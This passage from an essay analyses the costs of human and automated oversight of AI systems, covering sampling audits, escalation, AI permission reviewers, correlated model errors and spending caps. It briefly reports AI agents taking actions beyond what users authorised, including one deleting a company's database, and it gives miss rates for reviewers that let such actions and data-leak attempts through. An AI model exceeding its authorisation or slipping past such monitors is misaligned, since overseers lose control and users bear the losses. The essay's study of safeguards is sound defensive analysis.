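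Another explanation is that medical law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so a human check is the default and Nolla needed the state's permission to reduce it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can't grant such an agreement alone, because the agency that regulates the industry must take part. Licensing boards may defend a doctor's role partly to protect doctors' incomes, which would keep checks in place even where they prevent little harm.

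But a licence doesn't make a review careful, as Cigna's doctors showed when they denied claims in 1.2 seconds each. Licensing can explain why a doctor is involved, but the time the doctor spends on a case is better explained by who bears the loss.

Military targeting is also more secretive than medicine. The Swedish researchers could follow each woman for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed, but the US military may not know which of its mistakes involved AI. It accepted that a 2024 strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and sent his family a letter of condolence. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but the military now says it can't tell whether that one did, according to Airwars. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks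 the answer afterwards.

Without those records, a commander would struggle to choose the right amount of checking. Secrecy also reduces what officials lose from a mistake, since voters can't punish one they don't know about. The two explanations are therefore hard to separate, particularly when officials delay an investigation's release until after an election.

The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team, from ten members to one, are harder to explain by liability, because Iranian families had no more power to sue before the cuts than after them. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, sharply reduced it. Lawfare argues that the military already has the tools to reduce civilian harm and lacks only the institutional commitment. Political leaders can evidently choose to protect people who have no power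 over them, and their successors can reverse that choice.

Human review under pressure also failed long before Maven. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor recounts that investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

Medicine and war differ in too many ways for this contrast to settle the question. A fairer test would compare strikes by the same military. American doctrine normally requires a trained controller to clear each air attack close to friendly troops, who could be killed if it went wrong. That supports the loss explanation, but these attacks are also harder to aim safely because the troops are nearby and may be moving. The comparison would be much more informative if the military published review times and error rates for strikes near friendly troops and strikes near civilians.

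## Cheaper substitutes for checking every item

Reviewing only a small share of an AI system's work is dangerous only if nothing else stops the errors or limits the damage. A system that sends payments without human approval can be safer than one with an inattentive reviewer if it can't send more than $200 and the bank can reverse the transfer. An organisation that can't afford to check everything can audit a random sample, send people only the doubtful cases, have a second AI model review the first one's work, or restrict what the system can do.

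### Sampling audits and the rule of three

A sampling audit of a good system may find no errors, but that doesn't mean there are none. If the error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all find a correct output is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest plausible error rate is the one that would produce such a clean result only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

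p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to doctors who read about or achieve a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can be confident only that the risk is below about 1%.

The table shows what a clean audit costs with the routine and specialist reviewers from the earlier examples.

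| Error rate to rule out | Clean checks needed | Cost at $1.17 each | Cost at $50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $351 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $3,510 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $35,100 | $1.5 million |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every error. A specialist who catches half of them would need 60,000 clean checks to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, at a cost of $3 million. Even with perfect reviewers, finding a single error in 30,000 checks would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300, rather than below 1 in 10,000.

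The size of the audit doesn't depend on how much work the system does. For a company with 30 million routine outputs a year, 30,000 checks cost about a tenth of a cent per output. A hospital department with 5,000 cases a year would need six years to collect the same sample, and its software would probably have changed by then.

Auditing for severe errors takes more checks, because a firm can tolerate fewer of them. Suppose a firm wants to be confident that errors cost it less than $1 per output on average. If each error costs $100, the error rate must be below 1 in 100, and confirming that takes 300 checks with no errors. If each error costs $50,000, it takes 150,000 such checks, or $7.5 million at $50 each. Rare, severe errors are therefore the hardest to audit for, and an audit may find one only after the harm is done.

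### Escalation and its cost

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for what escalation costs in a process with several decisions per case. In simpler notation, it is

cost per case = a × N + (h − a) × E + λ × U.

Here a is the cost of an automatic decision and h is the cost of a human one. N is the average number of decisions in a case, and E is the number the system escalates. U is the number of errors among the decisions it doesn't escalate, and λ is the penalty for each of those errors. The formula assumes that people get the escalated decisions right.

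In a hypothetical case with six decisions, four are easy and two are hard. The system's error rate is 1% on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. An automatic decision costs $0.05, a human one costs $2, and an error costs $40.

| What the system escalates | Cost of decisions | Average cost of errors | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.30 | $17.60 | $17.90 |
| Everything | $12.00 | $0 | $12.00 |
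| The two hard decisions | $4.20 | $1.60 | $5.80 |
| Two easy decisions | $4.20 | $16.80 | $21.00 |

Escalating the right two decisions to a person costs less than half as much as having a person make all six. But if the system is confident about the hard decisions and unsure about two easy ones, escalation costs more than no human involvement, because the firm pays for two human decisions and nearly all of the errors still get through.

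Pal and Bhattacharya tested their approach on records of 251,734 purchases by a multinational company. They built a simple simulated agent that learned from the earlier cases and predicted the next step in the later ones. It escalated when a situation was rare in the records, when the next step was hard to predict or when a lot of money was involved. At one setting, 42.3% of the later cases never triggered an escalation, but only 16.1% of the later cases had neither an escalation nor a mismatch with what had really happened. So about 62% of the cases the agent handled alone contained at least one mismatch.

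Not every mismatch is an error, since the company's staff may have had two acceptable options, and a modern AI agent would probably predict better. The result still shows how small risks add up over a long process. The test also guarded against misplaced confidence with a rule that sends large payments to a person even when the system's confidence is high.

### Which cases to give to people

In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people classified statements correctly at each level of AI confidence and compared that with the AI's accuracy on its own. This comparison gives a way to decide where human review improves accuracy.

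| AI's estimate that a statement is true | Accuracy of a person who sees the estimate | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

People did better only when the estimate was between 33% and 69%. The researchers predicted that giving people only those statements would result in an overall accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 67.3% for people without AI help. A second experiment with new participants came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions for all five policies it tested.

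The method needs calibrated estimates, meaning that 80% of the statements the AI rates as 80% likely to be true are true. The researchers adjusted GPT-4o's raw scores using statements with known answers, and a firm could do the same with its own past cases. Even with calibration, one in 20 of the automatic decisions that the AI rates as 95% likely to be right will be wrong, and no person will see the error. That may be fine for trivia, but if each error costs $50,000, those decisions lose $2,500 each on average and should go to people too.

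### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer decides whether to let through another model's output or proposed action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that took over permission decisions from users, who had been approving 93% of requests, a figure the company later updated to 97%.

In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without review. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of files, makes the edits easy to inspect and undo. Riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, first go to a reviewing model for a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If that check blocks an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning.

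| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that exceeded the user's instructions and were missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that were missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The miss rate for actions that exceed instructions was measured on only 52 real examples, so it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, found a far higher miss rate on tasks that were deliberately ambiguous about what the user had authorised.

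Human reviewers can still miss far more dangerous actions than an AI reviewer. In the experiment where paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic found that the AI reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. At those rates, if 100 of 100,000 actions were dangerous, people would let 86 through, and their review would cost about $17,000 at ten seconds per action. The AI reviewer would let 11 through and cost $300 at 0.3 cents per action. It would also wrongly block about 400 harmless actions, though the agent can usually find another way to proceed. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

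Cursor, the programming tool PocketOS was using when an agent deleted its database, now has an AI reviewer too. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption for the user. Cursor tested it on 6,122 labelled actions from its own developers' work, along with invented dangerous ones. It hasn't published what share of dangerous actions the reviewer misses, so outsiders can't tell how well it protects users.

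OpenAI's version for its coding agent, Codex, shows how much human time these systems can save. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside the company. Codex took 9,280 within a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. The AI reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven, and only three led Codex to stop and ask the user. At ten seconds each, a person would need two hours to approve all 720 actions and half a minute for three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial actions that went beyond the user's instructions, and OpenAI warns that the reviewer doesn't guarantee security.

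### When two models make the same mistake

A second checker is most useful when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5% of false claims will get past both. If the first checker also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% will get past both, ten times as many.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If the checkers' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

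share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

Researchers measured an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors of pairs of openly available language models. If two checkers had errors correlated to that degree, and the first missed 10% of false claims and the second 5%, then out of 1,000 false claims the first would let 100 through and the second would miss about 21 of those, instead of the five expected if their errors were independent.

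Choosing a reviewer from a different company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues also used the models' internal activity, instead of their written answers, to judge claims. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose slightly. A reviewer's accuracy mattered more than its family.

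Adding more models has similar limits. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine model judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on less than 0.1%. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong in that test, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

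Even the average correlation can make a group of models look safer than it is. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. That estimate is based on only 17 problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so as models improve, a growing proportion of their remaining errors may be shared.

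These studies mostly tested models on questions with fixed answers, so the correlations may differ when one model reviews another's actions. People are probably more independent checkers than other models are. When participants in the fact-checking experiment worked without AI help, the correlation between their judgements and the AI's was only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones.

But an inattentive person adds little even to an imperfect AI reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six (about 5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The person would be more useful checking a few serious actions carefully.

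### Combining several kinds of check

Meta, which also uses language models to moderate posts, has built a system called RADAR that combines escalation with AI review for changes to its own software. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI tools had helped employees produce code faster than their colleagues could review it. RADAR first applies fixed rules that send certain changes to people, including changes to code covered by financial reporting law. A risk model then estimates how likely each remaining change is to cause an incident, and a language model reads the code. Most changes must pass every stage to avoid human review.

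The risk model lets people stop many more bad changes with the same amount of review. In the researchers' example, it flags 10% of changes, and these include 60% of the ones that cause incidents. If people caught half of the bad changes they reviewed, reviewing the flagged 10% would stop 30% of all bad changes, while reviewing a random 10% would stop 5%.

RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Because RADAR selects changes that look safe, they would probably have caused fewer problems than others under human review too. Still, the figures show that Meta can leave much of its routine work to software and keep people for changes that look riskier. This division of work is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts within a single workplace.

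### Limits and undo

RADAR also caps how many changes some automated tools can make in a day, and holds approved changes from these tools for a time so that a person can still reject them. Safeguards like these reduce the harm an error does, not its likelihood, so they lower L in the break-even rule, c / (d × L).

In the specialist example, a $50 check catches half the errors. Suppose a reliable backup reduces the loss from $50,000 to $500.

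| | Without a backup | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even error rate | 0.2% | 20% |
| Average loss per unchecked output, at a 1% error rate | $500 | $5 |
| Average saving from a $50 check | $250 | $2.50 |

If the backup costs $2 per output, the firm spends or loses an average of $7 per output without any human check, compared with $300 if it used the specialist and no backup.

A spending cap also works when the firm doesn't know the error rate. If a purchasing agent can spend at most $2,000 a day, no fault can make it spend more than that in a day, however common or rare faults are. This makes limits particularly useful for the severe errors that audits can't measure. A delay is less dependable because it helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends.

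Restricting an agent's permissions can rule out some errors entirely. An agent that has no way to delete a database can't delete one by mistake. Adding an AI reviewer needn't weaken that protection, since OpenAI describes its own reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". But these limits take work to set up. Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new configuration for each added ability, and that tasks requiring network access break the isolation. The limits also have to cover every way the agent could do the damage, including forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS.

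*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes companies that use permissions and human checks for actions that are hard to undo. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro block some deletion commands outright. At the payroll company Gusto, one engineer turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and checks each action personally. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so other users may be less careful.

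An undo button is useful only if it undoes the harm. Restoring a database, for example, doesn't retrieve a leaked file. Safeguards also differ in whose losses they reduce. A spending cap can protect both the firm and the people it deals with. A contract that limits the firm's liability also lowers L, so the firm will check less, but its customers are no safer.

### Matching the substitute to the work

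The best choice depends on the size of the loss, how often errors happen, and whether anyone can reverse them.

| Type of work | Most suitable substitute | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| High volume, with small and reversible losses | Sampling audits | Check the sample and fix recurring errors |
| Moderate losses, with frequent errors that the system can predict | Escalation | Decide doubtful and high-value cases |
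| Many quick actions, of which a few are recognisably dangerous | An AI reviewer and restricted permissions | Handle blocked actions and audit the approved ones |
| Large losses from rare errors that people can reverse in time | Caps, delays and backups | Watch for errors and reverse them |
| Large losses that nobody can reverse | Permissions that prevent the action | Check every such action that the system can still take |

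In the last row, an organisation often can't tell whether a human check is worth its cost. If an error costs $10 million, the specialist's $50 check breaks even at an error rate of 1 in 100,000. Confirming that the rate is lower would take 600,000 checks that find no errors, at a cost of $30 million. If the system takes the action 10,000 times a year, checking every action would cost $500,000 a year and take 60 years to reach that number.
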